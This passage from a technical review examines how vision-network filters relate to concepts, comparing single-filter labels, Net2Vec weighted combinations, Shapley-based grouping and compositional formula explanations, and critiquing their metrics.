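PASCAL-Part omits many parts, such as car door handles, so it can't be used to count all the filters that respond to parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore used human judgement. For each pairing of one of the 256 conv5 filters with one of 16 kinds of object, an annotator saw the ten images of that object that activated the filter most, with the active areas highlighted. The annotator decided whether the highlighted areas in at least seven of the ten images showed the same thing and, if so, named it. Two experts shared the work and gave the same type of answer in 79% of the cases that both judged.

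On average, 7% of the filters (about 18) responded to a part of a given kind of object. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, often a colour, a texture, a piece of a part or several parts together. Most of the rest showed no pattern the annotators could name.

The 7% is an average for one kind of object at a time. Gonzalez-Garcia reports that 131 of the 256 filters, just over half, responded to a part of at least one kind. Some of them responded to the same part on several objects, such as the legs of cows, sheep and horses. Others responded to different parts on different objects. One would have looked like a wheel filter if tested only on pictures of cars, but it also responded to legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

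By human judgement, 59 of the annotated parts emerged, compared with 34 by average precision. The researchers attribute the difference to the human test being easier, since it covered only the strongest activations. Of the 34 parts, 24 also emerged by human judgement. Most of the other ten have labels that people would rarely choose, such as "torso", where annotators preferred "belly" or "back", and "left side" of a bus. Annotators also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part lacks, including the hub and spokes of a bicycle wheel.

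### The filters that do most of the recognition

A filter can match a part without helping the network to recognise the object. To find the filters that help, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each filter's activation map to zero in turn and recorded how far the score for the correct object fell, averaged over all images of that object. They call a filter discriminative if this drop exceeds twice the standard deviation of the drops across all 256 filters. On average, only nine filters per kind of object are discriminative.

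Silencing those nine filters together lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while silencing the other roughly 247 lowered it by 28.8. The nine clearly matter more, but the researchers had selected them for their large effects. The two drops also add up to more than the original score, so they can't be read as shares of the total score. Silencing some filters raised the score. Gonzalez-Garcia suggests that such a filter might respond to an ear shape that is common in cats but also occurs in some dogs, and so contribute to errors on images of those dogs.

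Annotators judged that 40% of the discriminative filters respond to a part, compared with 7% of all filters. This is the study's best evidence that parts are useful to the network. But about 30% of the discriminative filters respond to other things, mainly pieces or combinations of parts, and 18% respond to nothing the annotators could identify. The first version of the study reported the share of part filters as 60%, because it counted any filter with an average precision above 30 for some part.

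### How far the regressor and the search flatter the network

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say they designed the test to favour the network. They ignore the background outside the object, test on images the network was trained on, correct every box and search for the best set of filters. If most parts still fail to emerge, that failure is convincing, but these advantages make the successes less secure.

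Much of the score comes from the regressor. Without it, the mean average precision of the best single conv5 filters falls from 19.0 to 6.1. Some of this help is reasonable, because receptive fields rarely fit parts. But the regressor also has access to the peak's position in the crop. Every crop shows one object at the same size, so large parts tend to be in the same place, and the regressor can learn that place with little information from the filter.

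The results for conv1 suggest that this happens. Its filters respond to edges and colours in tiny patches, and without the regressor they score zero on the torsos of horses and cows. With it, the best one scores 48.7 on horses' torsos and another scores 73.0 on bottle bodies, both far above the threshold of 30. Edge and colour filters don't represent torsos, so for large parts an average precision above 30 does not show that a filter represents the part. The evidence is much stronger for bicycle wheels and people's heads, where conv5 filters score over 40 points more than conv1 filters.

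A fairer baseline would be a box that ignores the activations and is always placed where the part usually appears. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) used controls of this kind on a vision transformer, after sorting its image patches into groups by their internal activations. For beagles, 95.0% of the area covered by the relevant groups lay inside the box around the dog, compared with 95.7% for a disc of the same size in the middle of the picture. For school buses, the figures were 94.7% for the groups and 81.6% for the disc. The groups also matched annotated parts at least 11 times better than shifted groups or groups from another image, so position alone could not explain the match. The agreement was still weak, at 0.12 or less on a scale where 1 is perfect.

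The genetic algorithm adds a smaller bias. It appears to choose each set of filters using the same images on which the set is then scored, so some of the 5.2 points that sets gain in conv5 may be due to chance and would not carry over to new photographs. This risk is greatest for parts with few annotated instances.

The test is harsh in one respect, because a set is a union and can't use evidence that filters provide only in combination. Three filters might each fire on wheels, plates and clocks, but fire together only on wheels. Their union would include every false alarm, so the search would reject them. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that most of conv5's information takes this form, with several filters having to fire together to tell one kind of object from another.

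## The view that sets of filters detect concepts: weighting every filter in a layer

In a weighted sum, one filter can cancel another's false positives, which is impossible in a union. If one filter fires on wheels and plates and a second fires only on plates, weighting them 1 and −1 keeps the response to wheels and cancels the response to plates. Fong and Vedaldi built Net2Vec on this idea. For each concept, they learn a weight for every filter in a layer, then measure how much better the weighted combination does than the best single filter.

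### More concepts than filters

They expected single filters to fall short because a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts that a network may need to interpret a complex scene. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 filters, while Broden has 1,197 concepts. If each filter stood for one concept, at least 941 concepts would have no filter. There are more than enough combinations of filters to cover them, since 256 filters form 32,640 pairs.

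The argument is sound but limited. It assumes that the layer represents all these concepts, but AlexNet learned only to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object and may not represent Broden's "ticket counter". It also assumes that the layer has fewer filters than there are concepts, but ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has 2,048 filters, more than the number of concepts in Broden. Even if some concepts must share filters, "dog" could still have its own, and only measurement can show whether it does.

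### Learning the weights

Fong and Vedaldi mainly study an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They use the 682 Broden concepts with outlined regions and divide the images into a training set and a validation set. The predicted mask M comes from the weighted-sum formula given earlier, with each filter's threshold again set so that 0.5% of its activations pass. Training adjusts the weights until M resembles the annotated region L, which is 1 on the concept's pixels and 0 elsewhere. It does so by minimising

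loss = −(1/N) Σ [ α · M · L + (1 − α) · (1 − M) · (1 − L) ]

where N is the number of images and the sum runs over images and pixels. The number α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept fills. If wheels fill 2% of an average image, α is 0.98, and each wheel pixel counts 49 times as much as any other pixel. Without this adjustment, an empty mask would already be right on 98% of the pixels.

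The adjustment gives wheel pixels and other pixels equal total weight, even though other pixels are 49 times as common, so training rewards a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate equally. But Fong and Vedaldi score the result by IoU, which penalizes false alarms much more heavily when the concept is small. A mask that covers every wheel pixel and 2% of the rest has a nearly perfect loss, but about half of the mask is wrong, so its IoU is only about 0.5.

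The threshold also limits how much the filters can combine. If each filter is active at 0.5% of positions, on average only 1.3 of the 256 are active at any one position. The weighted sum usually has few nonzero terms, and probably works much like a union in which some filters can cancel others.

### Weights against the best filter

Fong and Vedaldi compare the weighted combination of filters with the single filter that has the highest IoU for the concept on the training images. They score both on validation images that contain the concept, so neither score can be inflated by a chance fit to the images used for scoring, as scores could be in the genetic search for sets.

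They tested a second task, deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, for 1,189 concepts. Here the inputs are each filter's average activation over the whole image, without a threshold, and the formula includes a constant term. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the learned weights do at least as well as the best filter.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
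|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Deciding whether it is present | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

In *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, Fong and Vedaldi report gains of up to 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy. But the percentages include ties, and some of the wins mean very little. In conv1, for example, the best filter for "wave" has an IoU of 0.0000, so any set of weights would do at least as well.

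In the first row, the advantage of weights shrinks in later layers, probably because outlining gets harder as the maps get coarser. A conv5 map has 169 positions, so a concept that fills 1% of an image covers fewer than two of them. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of the concepts on which weights do worse than single filters are about this small, and they describe training on them as unstable. The second row suggests that single filters do not become more adequate in later layers, because the advantage of weights does not shrink there.

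The remaining failures mostly involve rare concepts. With 256 weights and only 10 to 100 training images, the weights can fit quirks of those images that are absent from the validation set. This also explains the failures on the second task. Of the 133 concepts for which the weights did worse than a single filter at conv5, 103 had at most 20 training images showing the concept, and all but one had fewer than 100. These failures are therefore weak evidence that a single filter is enough for the concept.

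The wins on colours, where weighted combinations beat the best single filter by up to a factor of four, are also less informative than they look. Broden's eleven colour names cover every pixel, so the average colour takes up about 9% of the total area. A filter that is active on 0.5% of positions can cover at most about one eighteenth of that, however well it responds to the colour, while a combination of many filters can cover much more. This limit hardly affects most objects, because an object that fills a fifth of 100 images takes up only about 0.03% of a collection of 60,000.

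Weighting the filters also improved average scores in other networks, by a factor of two to four in VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNets trained with human labels. In AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by tracking objects in video or predicting sounds, scores improved by a factor of five to six. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the networks trained without labels spread concepts over more filters. This is consistent with Bau and colleagues finding few object detectors in such networks, although a large factor is also easier to reach from a low starting score.

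### How many filters a concept needs

To see how many filters matter, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the filters with the largest weights, positive or negative, and learned new weights for them. At conv5, outlining a concept worked best with about eight filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Deciding whether a concept was present took more filters. Performance stopped improving at about 50 filters for most kinds of concept, and at about 15 for scenes.

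The figure for objects is close to the average of 18 filters in Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' sets for object parts. Any solution with 16 filters is also a solution with 256, with the other 240 weights set to zero, so if adding filters makes the result worse, the cause is the training procedure or overfitting, not the layer. The peak therefore doesn't show that an object occupies about 16 filters. Individual concepts also vary a lot. Scores for airplanes and sofas kept rising as filters were added, those for birds and cows peaked early and then fell slightly, and those for bottles and chairs were low and fell as soon as a second filter was added.

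### Overlap without containment

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each filter is the best match for. About 15% of conv1 filters are the best match for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task, and many filters in other layers are the best match for none.

However, a filter can be a layer's best match for a concept and still match it poorly. One conv1 filter is the best of that layer's 64 filters for 44 concepts, including bird feeders, the colour red, taillights, meat and people. It probably responds to red. Only six of the 44 matches exceed Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04, and the IoU for people is 0.016. The filter matches so many concepts mostly because conv1 has no good filter for them.

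The evidence from conv5 is better. Thirteen of its filters have an IoU above 0.15 for two or more concepts on both the training and validation images. One matches horses, sheep and cows with IoUs of about 0.2 each, and the images suggest that it responds to the torsos of grazing animals. Another matches both washing machines and tunnels. These filters respond to more than one labelled concept, but they make up only 5% of the layer.

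The opposite error, missing the concept, is more common. For dogs and for trains, the best filter has an IoU of zero on many images that contain the concept, often because none of its activations passes the threshold. The filter that best matches trains also gives prominent false alarms. The first image of a train ranks only 27th among those that activate it most strongly. The learned weights did better on both counts and produced sensible masks for dogs and airplanes even on images with scores near the bottom of the range.

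Fong and Vedaldi base their Venn diagram of partial overlap on these cases. They establish partial overlap for many pairs of filter and concept, but not all. Single filters still matter. At conv5, for 82% of concepts, filters with a higher individual IoU also tended to get larger positive weights, a statistically significant correlation. The combination relies largely on the filters that Network Dissection would have picked out, and adds others to cover what they miss.

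### Groups from the network's own class scores

Net2Vec needs people to outline every concept in the images. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) replaces the outlines with regions computed from the network. It starts with ImageNet's class labels and arranges them using WordNet, a dictionary that links each word to more general ones, so a picture of a husky also serves as an example of "canine", "mammal" and "animal".

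For each picture, they calculate how strongly a small change in the activations at each position would change the network's score for the concept. They scale these values to between 0 and 1 and keep the positions with values of at least 0.5. These "responsible regions" replace the annotated regions. They then train a linear classifier to separate the activations in one concept's regions from those in the background and in other concepts' regions.

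Wang and colleagues don't use the classifier's weights to rank the filters, because filters can depend on one another. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. Suppose filters A and B are useless alone but identify birds perfectly together. Whichever joins first adds nothing, and the other adds everything, so averaged over both orders each gets half the credit. With hundreds of filters there are far too many orders to try, so the researchers draw random groups S and compute

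φ = average over r of | average over S of ( L(S and d) − L(S) ) |

where r is the activation at one position, d is the filter and L is the classifier's confidence when it can use only the filters in brackets. The other filters receive random values.

The scores form a table with a row for each filter and a column for each concept. Sorting a column shows which filters contribute most to a concept, and sorting a row shows which concepts a filter contributes to. In a late layer of VGG-19, filter 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the training labels covered only particular classes such as huskies. Filter 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier also fired on car wheels.

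Wang and colleagues tested the groups by using them to find objects. They trained a classifier for "animal" on the highest-scoring filters of a layer and counted how often the box it produced had an IoU above 0.5 with the true box around a bird. In VGG-16, accuracy was 66.6% with the top 10% of filters and did not improve with the top 80%. In ResNet-50, it rose from 60.2% with the top 10% to 80.2% with the top 80%, a better result than that of methods designed for this task and retrained on birds. The concept seems to be concentrated in a few filters in VGG-16 and spread over most of the layer in ResNet-50.

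In a second test, twenty filters chosen by Shapley value located objects better than twenty chosen by the size of their weights or twenty chosen at random. A large weight therefore does not reliably indicate a large contribution.

The true boxes provide an independent check on regions that would otherwise come entirely from the network. But every picture in the bird collection contains a bird, so the first test measures whether the classifier finds the right place, not how often it fires when there is no bird. The Shapley score also ignores signs, so a filter that counts strongly against birds can rank as high as one that counts for them. A filter can therefore be called "responsible for birds" without being active on them.

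### Groups from shared visual features

*NeurFlow* also doesn't use outlines. It cuts pictures of one class into patches of different sizes and defines a filter's concept as the 50 patches that activate it most. For each filter, it then looks for the filters in the previous layer whose removal would most change which patches are in that top 50. Trying every combination is impossible, so it estimates each filter's influence from gradients and keeps the 16 with the most influence.

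The method first clusters each filter's patches by the activations they produce across the layer, so a filter that responds to petals and to leaves would have two sets of patches. It then clusters the sets from different filters, and filters whose sets are in the same cluster form a group. One filter can belong to several groups. A language model that accepts images names the feature each group shares.

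Most of the tests examine which filters the method keeps, not how it groups them. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, silencing the chosen filters reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of random ones. At one late layer of GoogLeNet, silencing the chosen filters reduced accuracy almost to zero, while silencing random ones had little effect. This is good evidence that the chosen filters matter for the class, although random filters are an easy baseline to beat. The same result could also occur if the method grouped the filters wrongly.

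The researchers tested the groups themselves in a case study of the class "bee" in ResNet-50. The method found groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. When the researchers silenced each group, the pictures whose bee score fell most showed the matching feature. They do not report how many pictures with petals left the petal group inactive, so that group's hit rate is unknown.

A group's meaning also doesn't match the rule for detecting it. The meaning is a union, but the group's confidence is the geometric mean of its members' activations, each divided by its maximum. Two members at 0.9 give a confidence of 0.9, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.01 give less than 0.1. In practice, all members have to be active, so the group may miss patches of its own concept that activate only one member.

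### Object detectors and vision transformers

Net2Vec's approach also works on newer designs. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, applied it to six networks, including the object detectors YOLOv5 and DETR and the transformers ViT and Swin. A transformer such as ViT has no filters, but it produces a list of numbers for each image patch. Taking the same entry from every patch's list and arranging the values by patch position gives a map that can be used as an activation map. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) also trains linear classifiers of this kind for transformers and applies them to each patch.

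Mikriukov and colleagues found that a single filter did worst, 16 filters did better, and weighting every filter did best. The improvement from 16 filters to all of them supports the view that Net2Vec's peak at 16 came from its training procedure. However, this comparison puts single filters at a greater disadvantage than Net2Vec's did. It counts a filter as active wherever its activation is above zero, rather than only in the top 0.5% of its activations, so the single filter probably produces many more false positives.

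They mainly study what a single set of weights per concept hides. They learned separate weights for each image and compared them. In the two object detectors, the weights for "car" formed clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the other networks, which classify whole images, they found only the near and middle-distance clusters. Averaging the weights within each cluster gave masks about as good as Net2Vec's or slightly better, while averaging over all images gave worse ones. The weights for cars, trucks and buses also overlapped, partly because annotators had sometimes given the same vehicle two labels. A single set of weights for "car" can therefore work fairly well even if the layer has no single pattern for cars.

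### Reading a concept out of a layer

If weights learned on some images find wheels in others, wheels can be read out of the layer. This does not establish that the layer represents wheels, in the sense that training has given them a distinct place in its activations. The read-out could instead depend on things that accompany wheels, or on a small part of a representation that is mostly organised in some other way.

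*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of this danger, a network that passes its input through unchanged. People can outline wheels in a photograph, so the pixels contain all the information needed, and a sufficiently powerful program could find the wheels in the network's "activations" even though the network had learned nothing. This is why Net2Vec and its successors allow only a weighted sum at each position. No weighting of one pixel's red, green and blue values will pick out wheels, so if a weighted sum of a layer's activations does, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to find them.

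However, the filters need not have learned to detect concepts together. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that concepts can also be read out linearly from a large enough set of random features. It therefore tests whether the readable directions make up most of a representation or only a small part, and whether the read-out still works on unfamiliar kinds of images. Six trained vision transformers did better than random features would, but fell well short of a representation organised around the concepts. This objection applies less to AlexNet's conv5, which has 256 filters, than to wider layers. A comparison with an untrained AlexNet would show how much training contributes, but Fong and Vedaldi compare only trained networks.

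The weights reflect some real relationships between concepts. Each concept's weights can be treated as a vector, and two vectors can be compared by their cosine similarity, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In the outlining task, the nearest concepts to "dog" are "cat", with a similarity of 0.81, and "horse", with 0.73. Dogs and cats occupy different pixels, so shared annotations can't easily explain their similarity. Fong and Vedaldi also found that "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" is closest to "sky", but the similarity is only 0.17.

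When the weights are trained only to detect whether a dog is present, the nearest concepts become "muzzle" and "paw". The weights differ, even though the network and the concept are the same, because evidence from anywhere in the image now helps. A weight depends on the task and the training images as well as on the network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) accordingly describes Net2Vec as a tool for comparing whole layers, not for analysing their individual components.

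A stricter test changes what normally accompanies the concept and checks whether the same weights still find it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, calls success on familiar data "weak decodability" and success after such a change "strong decodability". If a red mug was the only target in training, a read-out might learn to locate the mug, and would fail when the instruction named a blue bowl. Net2Vec's validation images come from the same collection as its training images, so they test only weak decodability. Even strong decodability does not show that the model uses the information.

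Schwalbe and colleagues came closer to the strong kind. They learned Net2Vec weights for more than 50 concepts in seven networks, then cut the objects out of test images and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Masks for trains were 33% worse by IoU in front of machinery than on an average background, and 15% better on fields. Background clutter probably explains much of this difference, since masks for most concepts were poor in front of machinery and good on plain backgrounds. The results for cats are more revealing, because their masks improved by 8% indoors while those for most objects got worse. One would expect this if features of a living room increase the weighted sum for cats.

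The paper's results give little support to its warning that the weights miss wild animals on roads, which would matter for self-driving cars. The Net2Vec masks for red foxes were only 0.9% worse on roads than on an average background.

When Schwalbe and colleagues trained on varied backgrounds instead, the masks improved on pasted images and lost little or nothing on the originals. At least some of the dependence on backgrounds therefore came from the training images rather than the network. The new weights also pointed in clearly different directions from the old ones. As with the sets of car-wheel filters, very different solutions can perform about equally well on the same pictures, so it is risky to treat any one of them as the network's representation of the concept.

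A failed read-out is also inconclusive, because the layer may still contain the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information that is present in a layer and information that a linear formula can extract. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) gives an example from two vision-language models, in which an object's identity was hard to read from the vision part but became readable again further on.

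Sometimes the method fails because training doesn't find good weights. Mikriukov and colleagues note that training can get stuck on poor weights because Net2Vec's loss omits the logarithms of the standard version. In one layer of DETR, training failed completely on 96.6% of images when every weight started at 1, compared with 1.2% when every weight started at 0.

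## The view that one filter answers to a combination of concepts

None of the labels "horse", "sheep" and "cow" fits Fong and Vedaldi's filter, which matches all three animals about equally well, but "horse OR sheep OR cow" might. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) search for such descriptions by joining Broden's labels with AND, OR and NOT. They give each filter the formula whose region best overlaps its activation mask. Net2Vec does the reverse, combining many filters to match one concept.

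### How the search builds a formula

A formula marks a region of the image, just as a single label does. "Water OR river" covers every pixel with either label, "bed AND bedroom" covers the pixels with both, and "water AND NOT blue" covers the water pixels without the colour label "blue". Mu and Andreas score the region by its IoU with the filter's mask, using Network Dissection's threshold.

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify places, and used the 1,105 Broden labels that occur in ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. These labels form about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, far too many to score, so they used beam search. The search started with single labels and kept the ten with the highest IoU. It then extended each of the ten with every label in turn, kept the ten best results, and repeated this until the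 formulas reached a chosen length.

For unit 106, the best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.049. With three concepts, the formula becomes "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court", and the IoU rises to 0.121. The ten-concept formula adds batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, excludes football fields and railings, and has an IoU of 0.169. Mu and Andreas conclude that the filter detects sports fields, except football fields.

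"Bullring" was clearly too narrow, but the exception for football fields is doubtful, because a term needs little support to enter a formula. Write the current IoU as I/U, with both counted in pixels. If a new OR term adds i pixels where the filter is active and e pixels where it is silent, the IoU becomes

(I + i) / (U + e)

which is higher than I/U whenever i/e is greater than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.05, a new concept therefore raises the score if the filter is active on just 5% of the pixels it adds.

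Exclusions follow the same rule in reverse. At an IoU of 0.15, adding "AND NOT football field" raises the score if the filter is active on less than about 13% of the pixels the exclusion removes. The filter is active on 0.5% of all pixels, so the search would still exclude those pixels if the filter were active on 10% of them, twenty times its average rate.

### What the formulas gain

Across the 512 filters, mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for ten-concept formulas, an increase of 68%. Formulas longer than ten added little. The gain varies a lot between filters:

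| Filter | Best formula of three concepts | IoU, one concept | IoU, three | IoU, ten | Mu and Andreas's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court | 0.049 | 0.121 | 0.169 | sports fields |
| 3 | auditorium OR cinema OR theatre | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.230 | screens |
| 7 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 | fields of plants |
| 0 | reception OR work surface OR bar | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 | bars and surfaces |
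| 16 | ice rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 | gyms, windmills and other things |
| 24 | fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 | beds, fireplaces and other things |

For filter 0, the last seven terms, which include "NOT bottle" and "NOT drawer", add only 0.001, so a reader can learn almost nothing true about the filter from them.

Mu and Andreas checked whether the combinations make sense by inspecting a random sample of 128 filters and their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination. In 50 of these, the formula combines clearly related words, such as names for towers or things found in bathrooms. In another 28, the words seem unrelated but the images share a visual pattern. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a filter that responds to vertical rails, which Broden has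 no label for. The other ten respond to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue. The remaining 31% of the sample are polysemantic, meaning they respond to at least some unrelated things.

A formula lists concepts that overlap with a filter's activity, but it doesn't show whether they have anything in common. That is up to the reader's judgment. Mu and Andreas read "cockpit OR wave OR viaduct" as a detector of "dome-like things", but counted "fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit" as polysemantic, meaning that the filter responds to unrelated things. Someone else could easily have found a common shape in the second formula, or none in the first.

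Mu and Andreas also argue that the formulas show how specialised the filters are. With single labels, several filters often share the same label, and 15 of the 512 are labelled "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of the formulas belong to only one filter, and with ten, all of them do. But there are billions of possible formulas, so even filters with nearly the same function would probably get different ones.

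### Formulas for weaker responses

All these formulas describe only the strongest 0.5% of a filter's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that this gives a partial view. They use K-means, an algorithm that groups similar numbers, to sort each filter's nonzero activations into five ranges, then search for a separate three-concept formula for each range. The mask for a range covers the pixels whose activation falls within it.

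The table shows their averages for ResNet-18. The last column gives the share of 128 inspected filters whose formula for that range would also arise from random activity.

| Range | Mean IoU | Active pixels inside the formula's region | Filters with a default formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

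The weakest range has by far the highest IoU and the least meaningful formulas. Most are lists of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur from filter to filter. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range produced formulas like these, so they treat these formulas as defaults that the search returns when there is nothing to find. The IoU is high because both the mask and the label's region are large. A random mask that covers a third of all pixels and a label that covers half of them would have an IoU of 0.25 by chance. Scores from different ranges are therefore not comparable, and much of the method's overall mean of 0.15 comes from the two weakest ranges.

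Above the default ranges, the formulas become more specific as the activations get stronger, going from general things such as buildings or sky to particular objects. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialization, and note that the weaker activations often surround the object that produces the stronger ones. Enlarging the activation map probably explains some of this. The last maps of ResNet-18 usually measure only 7 by 7, and interpolation puts intermediate values around every peak, so even a filter that responded only to lamps would have a middle range that covers the wall behind them.

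Other filters match unrelated things at different activation strengths. The ranges of filter 368 match windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of the filters to be polysemantic over all their ranges, while Mu and Andreas found 31% among the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues treat their figure only as an indication, because the judgement is subjective. Their test is also stricter, since one unrelated formula among the five is enough for a filter to count as polysemantic.

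Weaker activations also affect the network's predictions. Masking any one of the ranges changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of predictions, and masking the strongest 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%. Masking the weakest range had the smallest effect, but it was not much smaller than the others, so an effect on predictions does not mean that a range's formula is informative.

### Whether long formulas fit the filter or the annotations

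The main objection to compositional explanations is that IoU is used both to choose the formula and to judge it. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, compared the best single label for each filter with the best three-concept formula. The formula had the higher IoU for 99.8% of ResNet-18's filters and all of AlexNet's. A search with more terms to choose from will nearly always find a better fit, so this result is hardly evidence about the filters themselves.

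Some of that fit may be due to chance, because Mu and Andreas search for combinations and score them on the same photographs. The genetic search for sets of filters carries the same risk. Many Broden labels name whole scenes and occur in few photographs, a handful of them in fewer than five. If a filter happens to be active on more than 5% of the pixels in those photographs, adding the label can raise the IoU.

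Makinwa and colleagues propose a different score, Detection Accuracy, which is the share of images showing the formula's concepts in which the filter's mask overlaps those concepts at all. The single label scored higher for 56% of the ResNet-18 filters and the formula for 43%, but in AlexNet the formula scored higher for 61% and the single label for 38%. Average Detection Accuracy generally fell as formulas grew to ten concepts.

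However, Detection Accuracy is biased towards short formulas. If the concepts in an OR formula appear in different images, the formula's hit rate is an average of the hit rates for its concepts. Adding a concept lowers that average unless the filter detects the new concept more reliably than the old ones. Like any hit rate, Detection Accuracy also ignores false alarms. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to choose formulas from the beam, 438 of the 512 filters ended up with a single concept, and the scores became worse predictors of the network's accuracy. They therefore use it only to decide when to stop adding terms. With that rule, 245 filters keep one concept. For 179 of these, they judged that the single concept summed up the longer formula.

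Mu and Andreas have a partial answer to the objection. They measured how often the whole network classifies correctly when a given filter is active, and found that accuracy was higher for filters with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31). The correlation grew with formula length, which would be surprising if the extra terms were only noise. But Makinwa and colleagues found the opposite trend with their own score, Detection Accuracy. On images that both activated the filter and showed its concepts, its correlation with the network's accuracy fell from 0.58 for single labels to 0.49 for three-concept formulas, while the correlation for IoU rose from 0.04 to 0.12. Each score correlates more strongly with accuracy at the formula length it is biased towards, so the correlations do not settle the matter.

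A better reply comes from images made to test a formula. Mu and Andreas pasted objects into photographs to activate particular filters and change the network's answer in a predicted way. An igloo pasted into a corridor quite reliably produced the answer "clean room", as long as it was large enough. A cradle pasted into a street was meant to produce "fire escape", but did so less reliably. These cases show that some formulas predict behaviour outside the annotated collection, though a few chosen examples can't show how many do.

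La Rosa and colleagues accept that length can inflate IoU, and propose reading several scores together. Two are familiar quantities under new names: "samples coverage" is the hit rate by image, and "activation coverage" is the positive predictive value by pixel. (They use "detection accuracy" for the hit rate by pixel, which is not what Makinwa and colleagues meant by it.) A third, label masking, hides everything in the image except the formula's region and measures how closely the filter's activations resemble the original ones. For the strongest 0.5% of activations in ResNet-18, the averages were:

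| | Single label | Three-concept formula |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Hit rate by pixel | 15% | 18% |
| Hit rate by image | 58% | 53% |
| Positive predictive value by pixel | 14% | 15% |
| Label masking (1 is identical) | 0.62 | 0.57 |

IoU rises by more than half, while the other scores barely improve or get worse. This is probably because formulas balance the two kinds of error. A label with a hit rate of 25% and a positive predictive value of 5% has an IoU of 0.04, while one with 15% for both has an IoU of 0.08, although the two rates average 15% in both cases. Both rates also vary less between filters for formulas than for single labels, which fits this explanation. A more balanced description is an improvement, but a modest one, because on average 85% of the pixels where a filter is most active still lie outside its three-concept formula.

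*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) raises the concern that labels with such low IoU scores may be random. It replaces IoU with the probability that a randomly chosen example of the concept activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen example without it, and tests whether the difference is statistically significant. This guards against labels unrelated to the neuron, provided the test accounts for the number of formulas tried.

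### Faster and exact searches

The scores may also be low because beam search misses the best formula. It can discard a label early that would have been useful in combination with a later one. Checking this was impractical for a long time, because even the beam search took La Rosa and colleagues more than an hour per filter. They reduced this to under two minutes by first calculating an upper limit on each formula's IoU from the sizes and outer bounds of the regions, then computing the IoU itself only if the limit was high enough. This cut the number of formulas scored in full from 39,656 per filter to 129.

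*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* extends this idea to an exact search. The algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension of each partial formula could reach, and drops a formula if its highest value is below another's lowest. These limits are most reliable for pixels with a single label, because two concepts can never share such a pixel and the effect of AND, OR or NOT on it is therefore known exactly. Only pixels with several labels require estimates. On Broden the exact search takes about 96 minutes per filter, roughly as long as the original beam search.

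The beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of the filters in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. But the optimal formulas scored only slightly higher, raising mean IoU from 0.073 to 0.077 among the affected ResNet-18 filters. Even the best three-concept formula that Broden allows leaves most of a filter's activity unexplained, so a better search would not raise the scores much.

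Sometimes the two searches return formulas with the same IoU but different meanings. For one filter, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the filter ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which doesn't suggest this. No photograph in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room, so both formulas mark the same pixels and there is no evidence that the filter ignores ball pits there.

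### Formulas with an open vocabulary

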